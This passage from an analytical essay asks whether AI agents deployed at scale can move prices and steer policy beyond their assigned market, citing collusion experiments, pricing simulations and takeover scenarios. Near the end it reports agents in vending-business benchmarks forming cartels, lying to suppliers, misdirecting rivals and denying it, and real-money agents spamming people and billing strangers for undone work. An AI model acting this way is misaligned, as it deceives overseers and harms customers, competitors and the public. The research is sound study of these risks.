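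The monitor estimates that one of these responses, the limit on the capacity price, saved customers $13.1 billion in the first two auctions where it applied. PJM estimates from a simulation that it saved another $13.3 billion in the third. The total of $26.4 billion is close to the $29.4 billion that the monitor attributes to data centres over four auctions. An analyst who predicted electricity costs in 2025 assuming that the auction rules would stay the same could have been wrong by almost as much as one who ignored data centres.

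Intervention may also prolong the shortage. PJM warns that a price limit can reduce investment, and Lahvis and colleagues find that developers hesitate to build power plants partly because they do not know what rules will govern future auctions. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). If each new rule discourages some investment, the next auction will be tighter and the pressure for another rule will grow. But PJM's simulation gives little reason to think a higher price would have produced many more plants in the short run.

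The political response has begun to affect the data centre industry as well. Local opposition has led to the cancellation of some major projects, and states are considering new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS said in July that this opposition could weaken the credit quality of data centre projects. Lenders would then presumably charge more, which would raise the cost of the build-out.

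### Who made the decisions

The build-out supports the effects claim well. Data centres have helped raise the prices that households pay for electricity capacity and laptop buyers pay for memory, and they have led governments to intervene in an electricity market.

The modelling claim also has some support. SemiAnalysis sells a forecast of the entire US grid that tracks more than 40,000 power plants, which a company wouldn't need to run an ordinary office. According to Boswall and colleagues, many developers have given up on PJM and are building elsewhere or planning to generate their own power. To choose well, they need to predict electricity prices and regulation several years ahead.

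By the earlier test for steering, the higher bills are a side effect. A company would still build a data centre if it had no effect on household electricity bills, and would probably be glad to avoid the complaints. The promise at the White House, however, was probably an attempt to influence policy, because it would have been much less useful to the companies if neither voters nor governments could respond to high bills.

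But humans decided to build these data centres and made that promise, so their behaviour is not evidence of what an AI system in the same position would try to influence. Such a system's orders would raise prices just as much, but this case doesn't show whether it would respond to the resulting complaints by ordering less, moving to another region or trying to change the governors' minds.

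## When many AI agents act alike

The companies building data centres are all enormous, but a group of tiny buyers can move prices just as far. Suppose a million households let AI agents do their shopping. The agents make mistakes because nobody can describe their own preferences completely. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that these mistakes may leave a household with a basket of goods that suits it badly at current prices, and may also change the prices, making them a worse guide to what people want.

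Agents' errors do not distort prices if each buyer has little effect on prices and the errors are independent and average zero. If one agent orders too much flour and another too little, total demand hardly changes. A household easily meets the first condition. Independence is less certain, because thousands of households may use copies of the same agent, and Hadfield and Koh warn that copies may make similar mistakes that do not cancel out. The average error may not be zero either, for instance if the agents favour a particular marketplace or a seller has learned to manipulate them.

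### The effective number of agents

Suppose that N agents each make an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the choices of any two of them. The average of their errors then has variance

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With n independent agents, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents whose errors would average out equally well:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

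A million agents with a ρ of 0.1 count as about ten independent agents. Adding another million would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the table below, each agent typically orders 20 percent too much or too little flour.

| ρ | Effective number of a million agents | Typical error in total demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.0001 | 9,901 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2% |
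| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

If these agents buy all the flour, and one percent more demand raises the price by one percent, a ρ of 0.1 typically puts the price 6.3 percent too high or too low.

For this purpose, ρ has to measure the correlation between the agents' errors. If every agent switches to a cheaper brand that is just as good, their choices are highly correlated but no agent has made an error.

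The effective number also depends on how users are spread across models. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.4 between agents on the same model and zero between agents on different ones. With four equally popular models, a random pair of agents shares a model a quarter of the time, so the average ρ is 0.1 and the effective number is again ten. If one model has 70 percent of the users and the other three have 10 percent each, a random pair shares a model 52 percent of the time, and the effective number falls to about five.

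### A large buyer that nobody owns

In an earlier example, farmers sold 1,000 tonnes of wheat at $200 a tonne, and the elasticity of supply was 0.5. Suppose 400 buyers of one tonne each use the same AI model, which leads them all to order 10 percent more. Together they want another 40 tonnes, which raises the price by about 8 percent, or $16 a tonne, if other buyers' demand stays fixed.

A single buyer of 400 tonnes would have had the same effect on the price, but might have ordered less because the higher price added $6,400 to the cost of the wheat it was already buying. Each small buyer's extra tenth of a tonne raises the price by only 4 cents, so none has a reason to order less. As a group, they have the outside effects of a large actor without its incentives. The effects claim is therefore true of them, but the steering claim is false because no agent chooses its wheat order for its effect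 on other prices.

### Correlation, coordination and common ownership

Two petrol stations on the same road might both raise their prices at five o'clock because they use the same software, which predicts a rush of commuters. This is correlation, in which similar models produce similar choices even if neither station responds to the other. The stations might instead keep their prices high because each expects the other to match any cut. This is coordination, and it does not require them to communicate. Under common ownership, a station keeps its price high because its shareholders also own the station across the road.

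These causes need different remedies. Giving one station different software would probably break up the correlation, but it might not end the coordination, because two different programs can each learn that price cuts are unprofitable. A regulator could instead hide each station's prices from the other or make high prices less profitable. Neither different software nor hidden prices would remove the motive created by common ownership, which lasts as long as the same shareholders own both stations.

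### Software that sets prices

The best-known early evidence of coordination between algorithms comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. Without communicating, the sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, meaning the price at which no seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to high prices.

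Figures from a later experiment with four sellers in the same kind of market show why punishment works. A seller earns 0.20 per round if all four charge the price that maximises their joint profit, and 0.08 if all charge the competitive price. If it undercuts the other three, it can earn 0.34 for one round, a gain of 0.14. But it then loses 0.12 in every round at the competitive price, so two rounds of punishment outweigh the gain.

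Some economists doubted that this would happen in practice because Q-learning usually takes a very long time to train. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for it at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not observe which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations qualified. Adopters' profits might have risen anyway, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to isolate the effect of the software.

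Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), reported the main figures in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in areas where none had. If a station normally makes 8 cents a litre, a 40 percent higher margin adds €1.60 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank. Adopters also became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did.

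Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. This suggests coordination, because software that simply set high prices should have raised margins there too. But the researchers could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software.

Language models can set prices above the competitive level without long training on the pricing task. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first ended by repeating the profit goal, and the second ended with a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, and much higher with the first. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes to itself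 with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. The researchers later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first prompt and 29 percent with the second. Garra also tested remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging agents for the damages they could expect to pay worked better, and adding another active seller worked best.

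### Mixing different agents

Sellers in real markets use different software and have different data and goals. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such differences often prevent coordination. Two patient agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 set prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 percent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less data about its rival. It rose to 36 percent with three patient agents but fell to 3 percent with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

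In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether it helps to use models from different companies. Four sellers used the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek in various combinations, and each combination was run 20 times for 200 rounds. In the table, 0 percent means the sellers earned the competitive profit, and 100 percent means they earned as much as a monopolist who owned all four. The last column is the average for markets in which all four sellers used the same model.

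| Models in the market | Mixed market | Same models on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

Mixing two models sometimes made the market less competitive. Mixing all four lowered average profits almost to the competitive level, although 3 of the 20 runs still ended near the monopoly profit. Lee tested seven mixtures, which also weakens the evidence for this drop.

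Profits were sometimes low even when prices were high. In 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Their identical starting point hurt their customers and also the sellers themselves, who lost so many customers that each earned less than half the competitive profit.

The way a company sets up a model can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and every 25 rounds chose how likely they were to charge each price, moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who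 checked only which models companies use would miss this difference.

### Traders with the same habits

A shared habit can also move prices when nobody is trying to keep them high. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had AI agents trade a share that was always worth 14 and told them how to calculate its value. Each of 14 language models first traded in a market of 20 copies of itself. Prices were typically off by about 10 with GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.2 with Llama 3.3. Twenty copies of an accurate model can price a share well because they have little error to share.

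The researchers then ran markets with 12 agents from each of two models. GPT-4o Mini's typical error fell to about 7, but Llama 3.3's rose to about 3. Markets were more accurate with mixing for six of the 14 models and less accurate for eight. Averaged over all the models, the squared error fell by about a fifth, so diversity helped only modestly. This is probably because the agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue. When one agent's purchase raises the price, others treat the rise as a reason to buy, so the price can make errors correlated even between different models.

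Ouyang and Sui could shrink or enlarge the bubbles by instructing every trader to ignore or follow recent trends. Someone who writes the prompt for many trading agents could therefore be a large actor in the market without owning any shares.

Better models may also lead traders to rely less on what only they know. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) gives the example of an investor who visits a supplier and learns that orders are strong. If an AI model has already inferred this from public reports, the visit changes the investor's forecast less, so less of the private information reaches the price. In Shimao's numerical market, the spread of advanced AI reduced the new information in prices by about 13 percent. But investors with weaker tools learned roughly 36 percent more from prices, which now reflected analysis they could not do themselves.

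In a related test with 50 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol responded about 6 percent less than the older GPT-5.2 to the same private estimate of a company's earnings. Suppose private information accounts for nine tenths of the variance in traders' forecasts and a shared reading of public data accounts for the rest, so that ρ is 0.1. If traders gave their private information 6 percent less weight and nothing else changed, ρ would rise only to about 0.11. In a market of neural networks, Shimao also found that the benefit of upgrading to a stronger model fell by 44 percent as more traders upgraded, so some traders might end up with different tools.

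### When similar buyers help

Similar behaviour by buyers can make markets more competitive. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents may search more easily and know more about products than human buyers do. A shop can charge a little extra if most of its customers never check prices elsewhere. If all its customers have agents that compare every shop, it could lose nearly all its sales by doing so. The agents' choices would be highly correlated, and this would keep prices close to costs. The same agents could cause trouble if they all made the same mistake about a product's quality.

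### What is known about ρ

Lee's experiment allows a rough estimate of ρ for one decision. All 220 sellers that used Gemini opened at 3.00, and all 220 that used Claude opened at 2.50, while opening prices varied among sellers that used DeepSeek or GPT. Differences between the four models account for about 40 percent of the variance in opening prices, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between sellers on the same model. All of these sellers had the same instructions, so ρ would probably be lower among companies that write their own prompts and use their own data.

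Researchers know much less about systems in commercial use. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Clark and Ershov have called for a census of the software that petrol stations use. In finance, Gong (2026) finds in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that official bodies often warn about correlated models but rarely connect the warning to how the systems are built.

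Researchers could not estimate ρ from price data alone, because all petrol stations raise their prices when oil becomes more expensive. They would have to remove the effects of such shared news, and know which model each company uses and roughly what instructions it gives. The estimate would also have to be precise, since an increase in ρ from 0.01 to 0.05 reduces the equivalent number of independent agents from 100 to 20.

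## Does scale defeat the plan of confining an AI to one economic domain?

Agents that share a model can move a market without any of them planning to. A single system that controls a large share of the market has a reason to plan. Its developer might still hope to keep its influence inside one domain by giving it a narrow task, such as buying supplies as cheaply as possible. An argument against this hope has five premises:

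1. A system can pursue a narrow economic goal well with a narrow model of the world only while nothing outside its domain responds to it.
2. AI deployed at scale can become a large actor.
3. Things outside the domain then respond in ways that affect the narrow goal, so plans that allow for these responses do better.
4. Capable systems will find such plans, or competition will select the systems that follow them.
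5. Some of these plans work by steering what lies outside the domain.

If all five premises are true, a narrow goal is not enough to confine a system at scale. The premises come from different writers, most of whom were addressing other questions, and some are much better supported than others.

The premises also support different claims about leaving a domain. The effects claim depends mostly on size, since a large actor changes prices or rules elsewhere whatever it is trying to do. The modelling claim, that the system cannot plan well without a model of the outside, depends on the premises about narrow models and outside responses. The steering claim also requires that systems find the plans that work best and that some of those plans work by changing what happens outside.

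### A small buyer's rule in a large buyer's hands

An AI agent might have the job of buying wooden pallets for one warehouse as cheaply as possible. The country's warehouses buy 3 million pallets a month. Quiet and busy months alternate, so a pallet costs $10 one month and $14 the next. The warehouse needs 1,000 a month and has room to store extra, so the agent buys 2,000 in each quiet month and none in each busy one. It needs to know only past prices to do this, and it pays $10 a pallet, while a buyer that ordered evenly would pay $12 on average.

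Now suppose the same agent buys for a third of the market, or 1 million pallets a month, and every extra 100,000 pallets raises that month's price by $1. If the agent orders 2 million in the quiet month, the price rises from $10 to $20, and two months' supply costs $40 million. Ordering evenly would have cost $24 million, so the rule that saved the warehouse a sixth of its bill increases this buyer's bill by two thirds.

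This supports the premise about narrow models less than it first seems. The cheapest plan, ordering 1.1 million pallets in the quiet month and 900,000 in the busy one, costs $23.8 million. To find it, the agent has to know how its own orders move the price of pallets, which is still a fact about the pallet market. It needs a model of the world outside that market only if something there responds to its orders and changes the price of pallets.

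Schlicht stated the premise generally, as a requirement that the process an economist studies should have little effect on what the economist holds fixed. A commenter on *Book Review*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex post about AI services, made a similar point about software. The commenter thought that a tool whose output changes the data it later receives probably has to take account of itself to work well.

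### Could many small services share the market?

Drexler (2019) wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* in reply to the idea that advanced AI will be a single agent with goals of its own. He expects AI to arrive as a growing collection of services that each perform some task and together could eventually cover every task, including developing new services. Slate Star Codex's review of the book gives the example of a translation app that is better than any human translator. The app would handle puns in hundreds of languages but would not try to take over the world, or even to get better at translation. Drexler argues that systems with bounded goals can provide the full range of services, and that having many of them allows competition and lets some systems check others.

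This suggests an objection to the premise that AI becomes a large actor. A thousand purchasing services could split the pallet market, and each would be as harmless as the agent in the single warehouse.

But a service that does only one thing can still be large in its market. The translation app, for example, might serve most of the world. A better version of the objection concerns who does the planning. Suppose one vendor's agent serves 1,000 warehouses that together buy a third of the pallets, and each copy minimises its own warehouse's bill. If all the copies bought only in quiet months, they would push the price to $20. They would presumably learn from this and spread their orders until pallets cost $12 in both months. Two months' supply would then cost them $24 million in total. As with the 400 wheat buyers that used the same model, no copy has a reason to hold back for the sake of the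 others.

A single system placing all the orders would pay $23.8 million. The vendor could therefore save its customers $200,000 every two months by letting one system buy for everyone, and it could probably get much more by demanding bulk discounts. Unless a rule limits how much one system may buy, a market that starts with many small services has some tendency to produce a large one.

Other writers reply that AI can have large effects without a large planner. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction but no single human or machine causes it. One describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until they need nothing from companies outside the web. For example, an automated warehouse might find that automated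 pallet makers respond fastest, and the pallet makers might find the same about automated sawmills. Critch attributes the outcome mainly to competitive pressure to produce. He calls such a process agent-agnostic because it would continue even if different agents took over its parts.

One objection is that the story doesn't explain where a company that faithfully serves its shareholders starts to act against their interests. Shareholders are people, and they would not knowingly fund their own extinction. A partial answer is that each company might do only a tiny share of the damage, just as each investor bore only a tiny share of the town's capital tax. The shareholders of any one company would then gain more from its profits than they lost from the harm it did. That makes the story coherent, but it doesn't show that the harm would be large, or that governments would let it build up.

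In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that even incremental progress in AI could slowly erode human influence over the systems that societies depend on, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe without any single transformative advance. They generalise earlier work on AI's possible effects on each of these systems separately. The combined effects might matter if, for example, a government came to collect most of its taxes from automated companies. It would then have less reason to listen to workers, and workers with less political influence would find it harder to slow down automation.

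*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism also applies to the economics. Limited electricity capacity and local opposition have already interrupted some data centre construction, and a production web would also need power stations and planning permission.

Both replies support the effects claim even if every service stays small, but they give little support to the steering claim, because no agent plans the outcome.

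But a group of small agents might plan better than any of its members could. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, agree with Drexler that businesses will often prefer cheap specialists to one expensive general system. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth hands out the work and writes up the results. The group can do financial analysis, although no member can do it alone. Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence could first emerge in such a network, possibly without a central coordinator, and that people might not immediately recognise it.

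The pallet buyer could use the same division of labour, knowing nothing about politics itself but paying a forecasting agent to estimate the chance of a new regulation. Limiting what one agent knows therefore does little to limit what it can take into account, as long as it is allowed to buy services from others. This doesn't establish that the group has a common aim. Drexler stresses that a system of many agents differs in structure from a single agent, and four specialists who write a report together need not agree on anything else.

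### What an outside response costs the buyer

Builders use the same timber as pallet makers. If the large buyer's orders raise timber prices, builders will complain, and the government may consider reserving the better grades for housing. Suppose such a rule would add $3 to the cost of a pallet. A buyer of 12 million pallets a year would then pay an extra $36 million on top of about $144 million. The next table compares four plans, using invented numbers.

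| Plan | Cost in advance | Chance of the rule | Cost if it passes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rule | $0 | 40% | $36 million | $14.4 million |
| Help pallet makers switch to low-grade timber | $4 million | 40% | $12 million | $8.8 million |
| Lobby against the rule | $3 million | 10% | $36 million | $6.6 million |
| Order from the minister's home region | $2 million | 15% | $36 million | $7.4 million |

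Ignoring the rule is the worst plan, so the government's response matters to the goal of buying cheap pallets, even though that goal doesn't mention governments. The rule would cost the single warehouse $36,000 a year. None of the other plans would be worth paying for, and the warehouse's orders wouldn't change how likely the rule is.

However, many specialised firms prosper with a narrow view of the world. A good pallet buyer may know very little about housing policy. Some of these firms are too small for anyone outside their market to respond to them. Large ones tend to rely on others for knowledge of the world outside their market, such as a trade association, a law firm or a company that sells forecasts. The plan to switch to low-grade timber also requires only two outside facts, how likely the rule is and what it would cost. The example therefore supports only a weak version of the modelling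 claim, in which a few forecasts are enough, as Simon's account would suggest.

### Would a system find these plans?

A system can arrive at a profitable plan by working it out in advance, or because its owners keep it and discard systems that cost more. The two routes have different weaknesses.

Working it out has become easier, because companies now build many agents on language models that already contain a lot of knowledge about the world. A purchasing agent built this way already has information about what lobbyists do. Drexler does not regard broad knowledge as a danger in itself. He argues that a system with broad knowledge can still keep to a bounded task, and that a translation service would translate better with more knowledge of the world. That seems right, but it also means that ignorance will not confine such a system.

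Even if an agent can influence the world, its training may give it no reason to care about distant effects. Suppose a developer rewards the pallet buyer each month for the price it has just paid, and the government's rule arrives 18 months after the orders that provoked it. The rewards then don't connect the orders to the rule. One commenter on the Slate Star Codex review, who was researching the topic for a PhD, argued that developers can build systems that are myopic in this way and don't care about influencing the world. The commenter thought that agent-like behaviour might emerge in systems that nobody designed as agents, but called this only an important hypothetical.

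This is a good objection for a system that learns only from monthly prices. It is weaker for an agent whose manager tells it to minimise the cost of pallets over five years and lets it make its own plan, because the instruction makes the distant effects relevant.

The instruction is also likely to mention costs and leave out much else that the company cares about. Slate Star Codex reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's worry that AI services will be better at meeting objective criteria, such as a corporation's profits, than vague ones, such as behaving responsibly. For example, the price of a pallet is a number that a system can work to reduce, but "Don't put too much strain on the timber market" gives it no such number. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward that a developer specifies to a contract, which can never cover every situation, and conclude that nobody can be sure what a trained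 system is optimising. If so, the five-premise argument may be wrong to assume that the system has the narrow goal its developer intended.

Selection could in principle favour steering without any foresight. In the table, lobbying beats switching to low-grade timber by $2.2 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of the total bill. If each agent's costs vary by 5 percent from year to year for unrelated reasons, an owner would need at least 80 years of records from both agents to be reasonably confident which was better, and owners replace software far sooner than that.

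Competition between buyers might even select against lobbying. The rule would add $3 to the cost of each pallet for every buyer, so if one buyer spends the $3 million to stop it, its rivals save just as much per pallet without spending anything. Competition favours steering only when the benefits go mainly to the company that does it, for example if its lobbyists win an exemption for that company alone.

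A model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh describe, shows how severe selection can be when the benefits are private. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some mutant machines multiply faster than the others, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them from working ones. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero, without any machine planning it. This result depends on the mutants being hard to identify, however. The model also selects for copying, so it gives no direct reason to expect that cheap purchasing will select for lobbying.

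Planning is therefore the more plausible of the two routes. It also depends more on how a company sets up its system, because the system needs a long enough horizon and enough freedom to choose its own methods.

### Preparing for a response and steering it

Under the earlier test, lobbying against the rule counts as steering because it would make no sense if the buyer could not influence the government. Helping pallet makers switch to low-grade timber would still make sense in that case, so it is not steering.

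If lobbying reduced the chance of the rule only to 20 percent, its expected cost would be $10.2 million, and switching to low-grade timber would be the better plan. Trying to influence policy is the better choice only if it is fairly cheap and fairly effective, and large actors that tried it have sometimes failed badly.

A company's purchasing department does not normally decide on lobbying. A pallet buyer may have no budget for lobbyists and no permission to write to a minister. Other people make those decisions, and Drexler argues that competition gives them little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems.

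The purchasing agent does have permission to choose suppliers, which is enough for the plan in the table's last row. It pays an extra 50 cents per pallet for 4 million pallets from factories in the minister's home region, at a total cost of $2 million. The rule would then threaten jobs there, which makes it less likely. This is the cheapest of the plans that use only the agent's ordinary powers. Barring the agent from lobbying removes one way to influence the rule but leaves others that look like ordinary business.

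Such a plan would be hard to carry out because the agent would have to know a lot about local politics to estimate its effect. It might also be fairly easy to catch, since a manager could ask why the company was paying 50 cents more than necessary.

But the agent itself may supply the answer. Drexler warns that optimising advisory systems for results favours those that manipulate their clients' decisions. Suppose the pallet buyer only advises, a human manager chooses the plan, and the developer rewards the system when total costs turn out low. The system can then gain by exaggerating a plan's cost so that the manager rejects it. Drexler's remedy is to optimise for results given the action that the client takes. A system rewarded for accurately predicting what each plan would cost if the manager chose it gains nothing by changing the manager's mind. Drexler adds that competition may still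 favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

An honest adviser would show the manager the whole table, and the manager might well choose to lobby. The AI system would have stayed within its task while helping the company steer housing policy. This would reassure someone who worries about what AI systems try to control, but a builder who needs timber would see little difference.

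The five premises therefore show only that a narrow goal does not guarantee confinement, because the best way to reach it may involve steering the outside world. They leave open whether steering will usually be the best way, and whether most systems would choose it.

### What agents do when told to maximise profit

The most relevant experiments come from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents by letting them run small businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes its original simulation, in which models had to stock a vending machine, set its prices and pay a daily fee. Two models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some. Some misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then began long, irrelevant digressions from which they rarely recovered.

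By 2026, models were good enough at running a simulated vending machine business that their methods had become more interesting than their mistakes. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It is told that only its final bank balance counts. It finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email, and some try to cheat it. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They may trade or cooperate, but each receives its own score.

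Several models tried to make money by controlling what their rivals did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reported that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then dictate the competitor's prices. In the company's other internal simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

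According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

Other models given the same kind of goal behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. It once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it had actually paid.

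A model could succeed without misconduct. In runs without competitors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied and ended with the highest average balance, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, came second with $14,428, and Opus 5.5 ended with $9,235. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed no sign of their deceptive tactics, but also performed worse. Many other things changed between these models, so the scores don't measure how much deceit helps.

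The experiments show that a model's goal alone does not determine how the model pursues it. Given the same narrow goal, one version of Claude formed cartels in every game and another refused every time. This counts against treating it as a general law that capable systems will find and use whatever plan best serves their goal. Developers also cannot rely on a narrow task to prevent cartels, since Opus 5 formed them despite having one.

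The simulations are weaker evidence about whether a model would leave its domain. Suppliers and rivals belong to the vending machine's own market, so a model that lies to them is steering inside its domain. Fable 5's plan comes closest to the steering claim, because a model assigned to run a vending machine intended to become a wholesaler to control another retailer. But even that plan involved only a few machines at one location. A business of this size cannot move wholesale prices or worry a legislature, so the runs don't test what a model would do if its business were large enough to do either.

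The models may also have treated the exercise as a game. Manthorpe (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model worked out it was in a simulation. A model that thinks its rivals are fictional might cheat them more readily than it would cheat real people, or it might behave better because it suspects someone is watching.

Experiments with real money avoid this problem, but so far the agents have mostly been bad at business. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It came close to success but failed in some odd ways. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models started 15 online businesses, which made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total. Each business had $1,000 in capital and 77 hours to make a profit without human help, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). GPT-6.2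 Astra's five businesses sold nothing, but it came first because they lost the least, an average of $89 each.

These losses are weak evidence about whether AI can become a large actor, because an established retailer could hand its purchasing department to an agent. The agent would not have to build a large business from $1,000 first.

The agents in the real-money tests also affected outsiders in ways that had nothing to do with size. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its service providers blocked them, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. None of the seven businesses had any revenue. Andon Labs banned unsolicited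 messages in its own test, which restricts what an agent may do without changing its goal.

A more direct test of the steering claim would put an agent in charge of a third of a simulated pallet market, with builders who need the same timber and a ministry that responds to them. The researchers would repeat the runs with a ministry that introduces its rule just as often but ignores what the agent does. The agent would have reason to prepare for the rule in both versions, so anything it did only when the ministry could respond would be good evidence of steering. Further runs with a thousandth of the orders would show whether that behaviour depended on the agent's size.

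## Rules that keep a large actor's effects inside one market

If a narrow task does not reliably keep an AI system inside one market, rules imposed from outside might do better. Regulators have long tried to stop trouble in one part of the economy from spreading. They cap how much of a commodity one trader can hold, keep household deposits away from investment banking, and halt trading when prices fall too fast.

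### Position limits

A position limit, such as the one Comex imposed on silver traders in 1980, matters most in the month when the futures contracts fall due. Suppose warehouses hold 100,000 tonnes of deliverable wheat, and one trader has contracts to buy 120,000 tonnes. Some sellers cannot find wheat to deliver, so they have to buy back their contracts at whatever price the trader asks. For 25 major commodity contracts, the CFTC generally limits a trader in that month to at most a quarter of the deliverable supply, or 25,000 tonnes in this example.

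Five traders at that limit could still corner the market together. The CFTC therefore adds up the positions of traders who have an agreement with one another, and of accounts under common control or with enough common ownership. Companies hedging a genuine business risk can exceed the limit. The limits also apply to contracts, not to the commodity itself, so they would not have stopped the Hunts from stockpiling silver.

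The European Union introduced position limits for nearly all commodity contracts in 2018. Two years later, the European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed them and found no meaningful overall effect on market abuse or orderly pricing, but it did find that they held back new and thinly traded contracts. The EU has since dropped the limits for many contracts outside agriculture. The review is weak evidence that limits are useless, because attempts to corner a market are rare and two years could easily pass without one even if there were no limits.

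### Separating banks

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 barred American banks that took deposits from underwriting most corporate shares and bonds, that is, from selling new issues to investors. One reason was a suspicion that banks had used underwriting to pass bad loans on to the public. *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994) compared similar securities issued before the ban and found that those that banks' affiliates had underwritten defaulted less often than those from independent investment banks.

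Britain has had a newer version since 2019. Its largest banks must keep household deposits in a subsidiary with its own capital and board, and they cannot use those deposits to finance investment banking. *Separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2020) found that the affected banks put more of the deposits into mortgages and cut back on underwriting and corporate credit lines. Mortgages became cheaper, but the large banks also gained market share, and smaller lenders responded by taking more risk.

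The British rule separated deposits from investment banking, but it also changed the mortgage market, because banks had to use the deposits elsewhere. An economist who judged the rule only by its effect on investment banks would have missed its effect on small mortgage lenders.

### Trading halts

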